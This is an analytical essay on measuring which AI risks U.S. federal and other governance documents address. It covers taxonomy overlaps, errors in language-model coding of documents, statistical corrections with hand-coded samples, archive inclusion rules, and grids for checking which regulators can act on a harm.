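Some of these errors come from overlapping categories. In the MIT taxonomy, "unfair discrimination" covers unequal treatment of groups, and "unequal performance" covers systems that work less well for some groups. A bill about facial recognition that misidentifies Black people could count under either or both. The taxonomy also lists weapons development twice, as a malicious use and as a dangerous capability of AI. Since a document can receive several codes, coders usually disagree about whether to add a second one, and a coder who usually adds one will find fewer gaps.

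Other texts name a cause but no harm. The EU AI Act requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. One of Schnitzer and colleagues' raters labeled the danger "incomplete data," which fits a list of causes. But a coder using the MIT subdomains would have to guess whether the lawmakers were concerned about discrimination, unequal performance or unreliable systems. Arnold and colleagues reduce this guessing by coding risk factors, such as bias, separately from harms, such as injury or financial loss.

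Even accurate coding can end up under the wrong label. The appendix of the federal audit swaps the descriptions of subdomains 4.2, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation," and 4.3, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm." Hung and colleagues report 160 documents that mention 4.2 and 112 that mention 4.3. If the descriptions are swapped only in the appendix, those counts are labeled correctly. If the coders used the descriptions as printed, fraud has 112 mentions and cyberattacks and weapons have 160. The published tables don't show which is right.

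Both counts are too high for either risk to look neglected, but the mix-up could affect a more specific finding. Hung and colleagues note that only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance and insurance, a sector that experts rate as extremely vulnerable to fraud. If those documents are really about cyberattacks and weapons, the 20% figure is not evidence of how documents cover fraud.

The early version of the *AI Governance Map* has a similar mistake. It numbers environmental harm 3.2, but the federal audit uses 3.2 for pollution of the information ecosystem and 6.6 for environmental harm. Anyone who merged the two datasets by number would mix documents about these two risks. Analysts can prevent this by matching categories on their full definitions and reading a few documents from each row before publishing the counts.

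## Using language models to code documents

Coding 684 documents for 24 subdomains takes 16,416 decisions, and twice that if two people code every document independently. Few research teams have time for that much careful reading, so the largest gap analyses use a language model. This takes much less work, but because one model codes every document, any misreading it is prone to can recur in hundreds of them.

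### The MIT and CSET pipeline

The federal audit relies on a pipeline built by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University that maintains the AGORA archive. In an initial pilot, five language models and six human reviewers classified the same six governance documents. According to Hung and colleagues, the documents came from several U.S. jurisdictions, and the team compared the cost of each approach and how often the coders agreed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best, and the team then used it to classify over 950 documents for the version published in October 2025. Mylius and colleagues expanded the pipeline to over 1,000 documents in April 2026. The current results use a snapshot of the archive from March 23, 2026.

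The model scores each document on every subdomain, now using the three-point rubric. It also records each document's legal status, the sectors and actors it covers, the stages of an AI system's life it applies to, and the kind of technology it concerns. Users can combine these fields, for example to find enacted documents that mention a computing-power threshold and give a particular risk good coverage.

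In the October 2025 results, the least covered subdomains were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. The same three are lowest in Hung and colleagues' federal counts, with 0, 9 and 16 documents. This is weak confirmation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded both sets of documents, which mostly overlap. If it tends to miss discussions of multi-agent risks, it would have missed them both times.

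### What a six-document test can establish

CSET's summary of the pilot names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the winning model, but neither that summary nor Hung and colleagues' description of the pilot includes agreement figures. It's therefore unclear whether the model agreed closely with the human reviewers or only more closely than the other four models did.

Even perfect agreement on six documents would be weak evidence of a model's accuracy on any one risk. If a model codes a subdomain correctly in all six, its true error rate on that subdomain could still be as high as 39% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Six random federal documents would also have a 92% chance of including none of the nine flagged for multi-agent risks. When models are compared on so few documents, the top model's score tends to overstate its accuracy, because luck helps determine which model scores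 highest.

A pilot with six documents is enough to reject a model that ignores its instructions, find confusing definitions and estimate costs. But the team later changed the scoring scale and the prompt, so even good agreement in the pilot wouldn't show how well the revised pipeline works.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar test in more detail. Two reviewers classified 10 reported AI incidents, first separately and then by consensus, and the team compared the consensus with the output of eight models. One of the classifications used the same 24 subdomains as the governance map. On that classification, the models that did worse than the human reviewers fell short by about 10 percentage points, or one incident, which the team sensibly treated as noise.

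The models did much worse at assigning incidents to the EU AI Act's risk levels. Four of the eight agreed with the human consensus less often than expected by chance. The team asked Claude Opus 4.6 to examine the models' reasoning and suggest clarifications to the prompt. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five classifications. But the team had tuned the prompt on the same 10 incidents it used for the test, so the result is probably too favorable. The team plans to check the result on incidents not used for tuning.

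A model can also match human agreement and still give unreliable ratings. On the severity of harm, the two reviewers' weighted kappa was only 0.31. The test is also of little use for judging how well a model codes governance documents. Each incident received exactly one subdomain, so the test couldn't detect a model's tendency to choose too many, and in the governance map a model can mark a document for all 24.

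The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so 69% of the time. A gap analyst should repeat this check, since the counts will change if the model's answers change between runs.

### Errors that the project reports

The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its model tends to mark risks as covered when a document contains governance-related language. According to its description of the map, the project is still carrying out a systematic validation study and meanwhile uses spot-checks to find mistakes and improve the tool. Spot-checks can reveal a type of error, but they can't show how common it is unless the team selects the documents at random.

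According to a newsletter summary of Mylius and colleagues' April 2026 update, the model tended to treat broad terms such as "risk management" as coverage of "governance failure," and it had trouble distinguishing the deployment of an AI system from its operation and monitoring. Its sector codes also depended heavily on explicit sector terms. If the summary is right, the model could miss a bill about automated lending decisions that never uses a word like "finance" or "banking," and some of the apparent gap in coverage of the financial sector could be a coding error.

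The "governance failure" category has caused the most trouble. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warned against using the category's high count in its early dashboard. The rubric requires a document to address the risk itself, which is meant to prevent the same overcounting.

The rule may not have solved the problem. Governance failure still has the second-highest breadth in the federal corpus, appearing in 267 of the 684 documents. It also has the most documents with good coverage of any subdomain, 107, compared with 73 for system security. These counts are surprisingly high for a category that is supposed to exclude ordinary oversight provisions, and they suggest that the model may still be counting them. The counts could also be high because some bills explain at length why existing rules are inadequate before proposing new ones. Reading a random 50 of the 267 documents could settle the question.

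If the count is too high, the audit may have missed a gap. Governance failure looks well covered, so people who rely on the ranking would have little reason to look into it further.

### How small error rates distort the counts

A short formula shows how far a coder's errors distort the count for a given risk. *Sensitivity* is the share of documents mentioning a risk that the coder flags. *Specificity* is the share of documents not mentioning it that the coder correctly leaves unflagged. The share of documents flagged, or apparent share, is then:

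apparent share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

If 1% of the 684 documents mention a risk, that is about 7 documents. A model with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity would find about 6 of them. It would also wrongly flag 3% of the other 677, or about 20.

| | Mentions the risk | Doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 657 | 658 |
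| Total | 7 | 677 | 684 |

The model flags about 26 documents, about 6 of them correctly. The apparent share is therefore 3.9%, almost four times the true share, even though the model codes 97% of the documents correctly. A model that never flagged anything would code 99% of them correctly.

An analyst who knows the error rates can reverse the formula:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

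With the numbers above, this recovers the true share of 1%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the specificity. If the analyst believed specificity was 98%, the estimate would be 2.1%, or about 15 documents, and at 96% it would be slightly below zero. Estimating specificity this precisely takes hundreds of hand-coded documents.

Judging by the actual counts, the tendency to find too much doesn't extend to every category. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 9 documents for multi-agent risks, so even if all 9 flags were wrong, its specificity on that subdomain would be nearly 99%. A specificity of 97%, as in the example, would have produced about 20 false flags on average. The model never flagged AI welfare, so it made no false flags there.

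A low count doesn't limit how many relevant documents the model could have missed. But even if it missed half of them, multi-agent risks would still be near the bottom of the ranking, so that part of the finding seems fairly safe. The order of the rows just above them is less certain. Environmental harm, toxic content and AI systems that pursue their own goals have 38 documents each, and inequality and declining job quality have 36, so a few errors could change their order.

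Errors can also be more common in some groups of documents than in others. Rules for public agencies are full of governance language, so the model may overcount risks in them more than in bills about entertainment. This would exaggerate how well public administration is covered relative to other sectors, and applying a single correction to the whole corpus wouldn't fix that.

### Correcting the counts with a hand-coded sample

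Statisticians have developed methods that combine a model's labels for every document with human labels for a random sample. One is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). To estimate the share of documents that mention a risk, the analyst starts with the model's share and adds the average difference between human and model labels in the sample:

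corrected share = model's share in all documents + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

A label is 1 if the document mentions the risk and 0 if it doesn't. The model flagged 267 of 684 documents for governance failure, or 39%. As an invented example, suppose people hand-code a random 100 of these documents. The model flagged 39 of the 100, but the human coders accept only 25 of those flags and find one document the model missed, for a total of 26. The average difference between the human and model labels is (26 − 39) ÷ 100, or −13 percentage points. Adding this to the model's 39% gives a corrected share of 26%, or about 178 documents instead of 267.

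The 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The hand-coded sample alone would have given the same estimate of 26% with a margin of about 8 points, so the model's labels narrow the margin very little here because so many are wrong. If the model had made only 3 errors in the 100 documents, the margin would have been about 3 points. The method keeps the model's errors from biasing the estimate, but it saves much human work only when the model makes few errors.

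*Design-based supervised learning*, described by Egami, Hinck and colleagues in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), applies the same idea to each document. Documents that nobody hand-codes keep the model's label. Each hand-coded document gets a corrected one:

corrected label = model label + (human label − model label) ÷ probability of selection

If the analyst selects 100 of the 684 documents at random, each has a 14.6% chance of selection. A selected document that the model flagged and a human rejected gets a corrected label of 1 − 1/0.146, or about −5.8. This number isn't meaningful for a single document, but each selected document represents about seven, most of them unchecked, and the errors cancel out on average. The analyst can then use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to test whether bills cover a risk less often than agency guidance does.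 Egami and colleagues show that using a model's labels directly can badly bias such comparisons even when 80% to 90% of the labels are right.

Documents don't need equal chances of being selected for hand-coding, as long as the analyst knows each document's chance and none is zero. Unequal chances help when a risk is rare. An analyst studying multi-agent risks could hand-code all 9 flagged documents and a random 200 of the other 675. If one of the 200 mentions the risk, the best estimate is that the model missed about 3 documents in all. But the true number could be anywhere from 1 to about 16, so even after hand-coding 209 documents, the analyst can't tell whether the model missed almost none of the relevant documents or most of them. It would be better to sample more of the unflagged documents that contain phrases such as "multiple agents" and fewer of the rest, then weight the results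 accordingly.

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. Since human coders also disagree with one another, the corrected count estimates what these particular coders would have found if they had read everything.

### When wrong labels change the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often labeling errors affect a study's findings. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and compared the results with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about one in three hypotheses, and small models for about half. Some of these conclusions were false findings, and others missed real effects.

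The study tested 2025 models, and more accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions, so the rate may be lower today. Errors were also less common for large effects, which is a reason to trust the difference between 332 documents on system security and 9 on multi-agent risks more than the difference between 38 and 36. The study found that common statistical corrections reduced one kind of error mainly by increasing the other, so they can't make up for a sample that is too small.

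Baumann and colleagues also showed how easily a researcher could get a desired result by trying several models and rewording the prompt. A gap analyst could do this without meaning to, by revising the prompt until the counts look plausible. The best protection is to choose the model and prompt before seeing any counts, and to publish both.

### What GPS-Bench adds

Policy analysis involves more than coding a document's risks. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict if an AI policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. Le and colleagues collected 1,233 laws and other policy instruments. For the main tests, people annotated 679 policy cases using cited evidence. A separate language model labeled another 4,235 records, each with a supporting source passage. Le and colleagues used these labels for training but excluded them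 from their headline results.

A check of the labeling model against human coders showed more agreement on structural fields, which a coder can extract from the text, than on fields that require interpretation. This is the most relevant finding for a gap analysis, and it fits the MIT project's experience. A document's date or issuing agency is usually printed on it, but a coder must judge whether a paragraph on oversight concerns the failure of oversight.

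The forecasting results show why a high score should be compared with that of a simpler method. A model that had only the text of a bill predicted passage with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on policies that passed and policies that failed) of 0.80. A simple rule that used only the jurisdiction scored 0.86. The model beat that rule, with 0.89, only after it also received information about earlier events. An automated document coder needs a similar comparison, for instance with a keyword search or a coder that never flags a rare risk.

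Identifying the affected parties is the closest of the three tasks to risk coding, because the model has to decide which roles from a fixed list of 34 apply. The best setup without training on the task reached an F1 score of only 0.39. F1 combines the share of a model's selections that are right with the share of the correct answers that it finds, and 1 is perfect. A small model trained on the human and machine labels together reached 0.62. Le and colleagues chose a version of GPT-3.5 as the benchmark's main forecasting model because its training data ends in September 2021, so it couldn't already know the outcomes. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what newer models could do. The task also differs from risk coding because a policy can affect companies its text never names.

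The training results suggest that imperfect machine labels can help train a model. The small model scored 0.60 at predicting help or harm without training, 0.63 after training on machine labels, 0.67 after training on human labels and 0.72 after training on both. Le and colleagues could measure the improvement from machine labels only because they had human labels to test the model on.

In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, GPT-5.2 identified passages in company documents that acknowledged any AI risk, then assigned each to one or more of the 24 subdomains. Human reviewers independently coded a random sample of passages to test whether the model did at least as well as people. For each company and risk, a person then reviewed the model's classifications, the quoted evidence and the original documents, and made the final decision.

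This procedure is slower than publishing the model's counts, but it should remove many false flags, including the kind that inflated the count for governance failure. It is less effective at catching misses, because a reviewer who starts from the model's classifications has little reason to open a document the model didn't flag. An analyst who wants to report a gap should therefore also read a random sample of the unflagged documents.

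## Tagging laws and government documents by the risks they address

The MIT governance map and the federal audit by Hung and colleagues both count documents in AGORA, so the archive's rules for including documents affect all their figures.

### What AGORA collects

CSET publishes AGORA through its Emerging Technology Observatory. A document qualifies if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI. Arnold and colleagues explain that it doesn't have to use the words "artificial intelligence," so rules on autonomous vehicles or synthetic media can qualify. Screeners reject bills that mention AI only in passing or in their "findings," the opening statements about why Congress is acting. They also exclude general laws that predate modern machine learning, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, though they include guidance that applies that act to discriminatory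 AI.

One person decides whether to admit each document and can consult colleagues on hard cases. The agreement test that Arnold and colleagues report covers only tagging, not these decisions.

The archive is much more complete for some kinds of documents than for others. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, its editors aim to include every relevant federal law and regulation since 2020, enacted or proposed, and every executive order. They include other agency documents if they are of "major popular or scholarly interest." They add state and foreign documents ad hoc and warn that these may not be representative. The interest rule complicates gap analysis because an obscure agency memo about an obscure risk is unlikely to meet it, even though that memo might be the only document that addresses the risk.

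Each entry is also labeled proposed, enacted or defunct, but these labels are a poor guide to legal force. The Observatory lists the *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* as "enacted," for example, although it is voluntary guidance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative therefore added its own distinction between "hard law," which courts or agencies can enforce, and "soft law," such as guidelines and voluntary standards. Of the hard-law documents in the mapped archive, 43% are enacted, 46% are defunct, and the rest are proposals, so more than half are not in force.

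### AGORA's own tags

AGORA's annotators were tagging documents with their own taxonomy before MIT's project began. Its 77 tags fall into five groups: risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance, and the areas where people use AI. A risk factor is a property that makes an AI system more or less likely to cause harm, and a harm is what happens to somebody as a result.

The MIT subdomains mix properties of systems ("lack of transparency"), consequences ("environmental harm"), and things people do with AI ("fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation").

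In an example from AGORA's codebook, a text requires clinical tests to demonstrate that a medical device detects gastrointestinal lesions. An AGORA annotator tags it as addressing harm to physical health. The MIT subdomains don't include physical injury, so a coder using them would probably consider "lack of capability or robustness," but might reject it because the text never describes the device's failure as a risk. AGORA's tags are therefore a better starting point for an analyst who wants to know which laws protect people from injury.

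The MIT subdomains are better for other questions, such as those about a race between AI developers or failures that spread from one AI agent to another. AGORA's editors adapted their risk factors from the NIST framework's list of the qualities of trustworthy AI, such as reliability, security, transparency and fairness, and nothing on that list corresponds to either risk.

The choice of tags also affects how many relevant documents an audit finds. The second part of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. About twice as many address risk factors as address harms. Even more propose support for AI, meetings of interested parties or new institutions.

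### What the federal study found

The table gives the breadth and depth that Hung and colleagues found for all 24 subdomains in their 684 federal documents.

| Subdomain | Mentions | Breadth | Good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 40.1% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
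| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 23.8% | 72 | 44.2% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation* | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 38.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm* | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
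| False or misleading information | 91 | 13.3% | 25 | 27.5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12.3% | 32 | 38.1% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12.0% | 24 | 29.3% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 41 | 6.0% | 12 | 29.3% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
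| AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
| Inequality and declining job quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0.0% | 0 | – |

*The study's appendix swaps the descriptions of these two subdomains, so their labels may be the wrong way round.

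The average document mentions 3.8 subdomains. The four most mentioned subdomains account for 42% of all mentions, and the four least mentioned account for less than 2%.

Most mentions are also brief. No subdomain has a depth above 50%, and 15 of the 23 that appear are below one-third. Across the table, only 30% of mentions count as good coverage.

Hung and colleagues suggest that documents give more attention and detail to risks that fit an existing regulatory category, such as privacy and security. Socioeconomic risks affect many industries and raise disputes about who should gain or lose, which makes agreement harder. Hung and colleagues describe multi-agent risks as new and highly technical, with little settled about who is accountable when agents cause harm. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account well for environmental harm. Governments have regulated pollution for decades,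 yet only 2 of the 38 documents that mention AI's environmental harm give it good coverage.

Reporting mentions only by MIT's seven domains would hide the low counts for socioeconomic risks. The domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm has six subdomains, and two of them, governance failure and competitive dynamics, account for 518 of its 629 mentions (82%). An analyst who saw only the domain total could conclude that Congress and the agencies write a great deal about socioeconomic harm, when most of those mentions concern weak oversight and the AI race.

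The count for competitive dynamics is also worth checking. The subdomain covers races that make developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems. A bill that urges the United States to stay ahead of China in AI discusses the race but not this danger, so the rubric should exclude it. If the model counted such bills anyway, many of the 251 mentions would come from documents that encourage the race. The depth of 16.3% is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

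National security is the most frequently mentioned sector, with 415 documents (61%), followed by public administration and scientific services, with 392 each. The documents also cover the two government sectors in the most depth, at 68.6% for public administration and 68.0% for national security. No other sector reaches 50%. Finance and insurance, the sector where coverage falls furthest below experts' ratings of vulnerability, appears in 93 documents, fewer than half as many as education. Its depth of 38.7% is similar to health care's and well above education's 23.6%, so finance stands out mainly for how seldom documents mention it. The least mentioned sectors are accommodation, food and other services, with 33 documents, and management and administrative services, with 36 documents and no good coverage.

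### One law, many votes

AGORA splits some large laws into many documents, and the federal study counts each document equally, so a few laws have a large effect on its results.

In the first part of the Observatory's analysis of Congress, 111 of the 147 enacted documents are pieces of the annual National Defense Authorization Act, and only five of those acts fall within the period. The other 36 documents come from 19 different laws. Defense acts therefore make up 21% of the laws but supply 76% of the documents, an average of 22 documents per act compared with about two for each of the other laws.

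This helps explain why national security leads the sector ranking. It probably also raises the count for system security, since the Emerging Technology Observatory attributes the popularity of its own security tag to the many defense documents. But if each act were counted once, a defense act that covers 15 risks in 15 unrelated sections would count only as much as a one-page bill. It would be better to report both versions and see which rankings change.

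Many of the documents have little to do with risk. One section of the defense act for fiscal year 2021 allows grants for teaching high school officer cadets subjects that include AI. Hung and colleagues' corpus also includes a section of a flood-forecasting law that creates a hydrology fellowship and names AI as a possible research priority. Such documents count in the denominator for every risk, so the breadth percentages are lower than they would be among documents meant to control AI. The ranking of the risks doesn't change, since every row has the same denominator.

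### Enacted and proposed texts

Hung and colleagues' tables don't separate enacted documents from proposed ones. The Observatory's analysis of enacted laws is the nearest comparison, though its annotators used AGORA's tags. The most common risk factors in that analysis were security, reliability and safety. In the federal study, system security ranks first and robustness third, so their high ranks don't seem to depend on failed bills or on a language model's coding. Governance failure and competitive dynamics have no clear equivalent among the common AGORA tags, so the comparison can't confirm their high counts. It also can't confirm the low counts for multi-agent risks or the devaluation of human effort.

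Proposals could affect depth more than breadth, because a bill's sponsors can write strict requirements that a legislature or governor later removes. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring California's 2024 AI Bills in AGORA* describes two such bills on powerful AI models. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and set penalties of up to 30% of a model's development cost. Its successor, SB 53, requires developers to publish their safety protocols and caps the fines. A coder would probably score the vetoed bill at least as high as the law that replaced it.

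An analyst who wants to know what legislators are thinking about should include proposals. To find out what companies or agencies must do, the analyst should count only enacted texts that are still in force, which will probably lower the counts in the small rows even further.

### State laws

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, within the federal study's dates, but the study omits it because it is a state law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Developers must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar requirements and a 72-hour reporting deadline.

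Adding both laws to the corpus would hardly change the result. If both mentioned dangerous capabilities, that subdomain's breadth would rise from 18.0% to 18.2%. These laws put direct duties on the companies that build the most powerful models, but each would count the same as the hydrology fellowship.

A count of state laws alone might rank the risks differently. When the Emerging Technology Observatory analyzed the 18 AI laws that California enacted in 2024, AGORA's annotators had tagged eight of them. Among those eight, transparency was the most common risk factor, followed by safety and privacy. Security, which leads among federal laws, was not in the top three. Eight laws are too few to establish a pattern, especially since they were not chosen to be representative.

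The MIT map gives some support to this difference. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists security, governance failure, robustness, privacy and transparency as the five most covered risks in the whole archive of about 1,000 documents. Competitive dynamics isn't on that list, but it ranks fourth in the federal corpus, with 251 mentions compared with 163 for transparency. If both lists come from the same round of coding, which the map's description doesn't confirm, at least 89 more of the remaining 300 or so documents must mention transparency than mention competitive dynamics. Concern about the AI race would then be much more typical of federal documents than of the others.

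*Regulating AI* (2026) examines reports by state AI committees, which come before legislation. The committees were concerned about privacy, misuse, overreliance on AI and possible job losses, but for each sector they discussed the risks in far less depth than the benefits. Their concern about jobs contrasts with the federal documents, only 5% of which mention inequality and declining job quality. The reports are weak evidence about state law, however, because a committee can raise a concern without anyone drafting a bill about it.

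### Laws outside the United States

The MIT map includes foreign documents. Its five least covered risks are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm. The first four are also at the bottom of the federal table, and environmental harm is near the bottom. However, roughly two-thirds of the archive is the federal corpus, so this agreement is weak evidence about other countries.

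*Most AI governance doesn't govern* is more independent, because its 21 instruments include the EU AI Act and international declarations, and its author scored them against a different list of risks. It found economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. Company policies covered risks from the most advanced models best, so counting only government documents would make those risks look less covered. One person assigned the scores, using a scale that gives higher scores for enforcement, which international declarations lack.

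Zeng and colleagues based the AIR 2024 taxonomy partly on eight EU, U.S. and Chinese regulations, so it provides another indirect check on what regulations cover. According to the MIT team's coding, the taxonomy appears to have no category for environmental harm, power centralization or misalignment. If Zeng and colleagues were thorough in extracting risks from the regulations, those regulations also contain little on these subjects.

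Text on socioeconomic risks was scarce in all three exercises, which used different documents and coders, although all included U.S. federal material. The order of the most-covered risks varies more. None of this work gives a count for a single foreign country to compare with the 684 federal documents.

### The cutoff date

Hung and colleagues' corpus ends on January 20, 2026, and states have passed many AI laws since then. The April 2026 edition of Orrick's *AI Law Center Monthly Updates* reports new laws in 13 states on subjects including chatbot safety, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing. A later cutoff date would not add these laws or Illinois SB 315 to the study, because the federal filter would still exclude them. An analyst would have to change both the cutoff and the filter, and collect the state laws independently because AGORA's state coverage is patchy.

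Even for federal documents, the corpus may not be complete up to the stated date. The Emerging Technology Observatory aims to add new federal documents within "a few months," so some from late 2025 may not have been in the archive yet.

The dates also depend on when the analyst downloaded the data, because AGORA's date field gives the day a document reached its current status. Suppose a member of Congress introduced a bill in 2025 and it became law in February 2026. In a January 2026 download, the bill has a 2025 date and stays in the corpus. In a March download, its date is February 2026, which is after the cutoff, so the same filter removes it. This could lower the count for the risk the bill addresses, even though the bill is now law.

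AGORA changes often enough for this to matter. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) was at version 1.24.0 on January 16 and had reached version 1.30.0 by June 16. Hung and colleagues cite a January release, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative bases its current governance map on a snapshot from March 23.

### What to record

Checking a count requires rebuilding the corpus and applying the same rules. The table lists the choices to write down, with the federal study as an example.

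| Choice | Federal study |
|---|---|
| Archive and release | AGORA; references cite a January 2026 release |
| Jurisdiction | U.S. federal only |
| Legal status | Enacted and proposed together |
| Dates | Last major activity from January 2020 to January 20, 2026 |
| Unit | One AGORA document, which may be a single section of a law |
| Weight | Equal for every document |
| Risk definitions | MIT taxonomy with 24 subdomains |
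| Coding rule | Three levels; the text must address the risk itself |
| Coder | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The analyst should also publish the coded data with one row per document. Each row needs the document's AGORA ID, its status on the download date, the law it came from, its score for every subdomain, and the passage behind each score above "none." Readers could then exclude defunct bills or count each defense act only once, and check whether a gap remains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative already offers part of this by letting readers search its classifications of individual documents. Reading all nine documents for a subdomain like multi-agent risks would take an afternoon at most.

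## Checking whether an agency has the authority and means to act

To find out which agencies are responsible for a risk, the analyst has to read the laws that give each agency its powers and check who may act, who must act, and with what staff, information and legal tools. A count of documents shows only which risks a government has written about. Many of the relevant laws predate modern AI and never mention it, so they are missing from an archive like AGORA.

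Whether a law uses "may" or "must" matters because agencies have limited budgets. An agency that is merely allowed to investigate a harm can lawfully spend its money on something else, but if the law requires the investigation, a court or legislature can hold the agency to it.

### Building the grid

The analyst starts by listing every body that could plausibly act, working from the places where the harm would happen, since a search for agencies with AI programs will miss most of the relevant ones. The UK has at least 13 regulators with remits relating to AI and none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Courts, tribunals and ombudsmen (who settle complaints without a court case) also belong on the list, because they may be the only bodies that can compensate a victim.

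The next step is to read each body's statutes and record what it can do, to whom and under what conditions. The notes should include the section number and whether the text uses "may" or "must." They should also show whether the duty comes from a statute or an executive order, because a president can revoke an executive order without Congress.

The analyst then fills in a grid of risks by function. Five functions cover most of what regulators do:

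- **Monitor:** collect information about whether the harm is happening.
- **Set rules:** issue binding requirements or guidance.
- **Inspect:** demand records or examine a system.
- **Enforce:** order changes, impose fines or go to court.
- **Respond:** deal with incidents and complaints, and help victims.

Each cell lists a body and the power it would use. An empty cell means the analyst found nobody with that power. Two names in a cell mark an overlap, which may provide a backup or lead each body to wait for the other. Staff numbers, budgets and sources of information go in separate notes, because a statute rarely specifies them.

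### One risk from start to finish

Suppose an employer's shift-scheduling software gives fewer hours to disabled workers. In the MIT catalog, this is unfair discrimination. Two British regulators have powers over it in every industry: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law. This simplified grid has a column for each agency and is based on UK data protection law and the Equality Act 2006.

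| Function | ICO | EHRC |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Must monitor compliance | Must monitor how well equality law works |
| Set rules | Issues guidance and some statutory codes | May issue codes of practice |
| Inspect | May audit an employer's use of data | May investigate a suspected unlawful act |
| Enforce | May order changes and impose fines | May issue notices and go to court, but can't fine |
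| Respond | Must handle complaints, but can't award compensation | May help a worker bring a case |

Every cell is full, so an analyst who stopped here would report that the risk is covered twice.

The notes on means lead to a different conclusion. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) includes an analysis by the law firm AWO of harm from software that manages shifts. AWO judged that the ICO and the EHRC were unlikely to prevent the harm because of too little information, too few resources, and limits on their powers and their approach to enforcement. The institute refers to the EHRC's "lack of enforcement powers," which is too strong given the notices and court cases in the grid. AWO more carefully says that the two regulators lack sufficient powers and have not always fully used the ones they have.

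A worker who wanted compensation would have to bring an equality claim to an employment tribunal or a data protection claim to a civil court. AWO considered this impractical.

If the software gives everyone erratic hours, regardless of disability, sex or race, equality law no longer helps because nobody is treated unequally, so the EHRC column is empty. Data protection law still restricts how the employer uses workers' data, but AWO found that neither law gives workers a claim over general working conditions.

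The analyst should therefore split the original row in two. Existing regulators have the authority to act on discrimination but weak means, so they probably need more money, better information or stronger powers. Part of the authority to act on poor working conditions is missing, and a larger budget wouldn't supply it.

### Asking who would act in a concrete case

AWO's analysis uses the *scenario method*, in which the analyst describes a specific harm and asks lawyers or officials which body would act, under what power, and what the victim could do. AWO answered five questions about each of three scenarios: the shift software, a lender that analyzes biometric data in mortgage applications, and a government chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits.

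| Question | Shift software | Mortgage check | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do legal requirements apply in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator probably prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the victim discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Does the victim have a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to use that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

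The applicant in the mortgage scenario has the best protection. The Financial Conduct Authority oversees a single sector and has strong enforcement powers, and customers can take complaints to a free ombudsman. But the applicant probably couldn't tell that the algorithm had caused the harm, and so wouldn't know to complain. This problem is easy to miss in a grid, which gives each function its own cell, because the later functions often depend on the earlier ones. Tracing the harm step by step in a scenario shows where the process fails.

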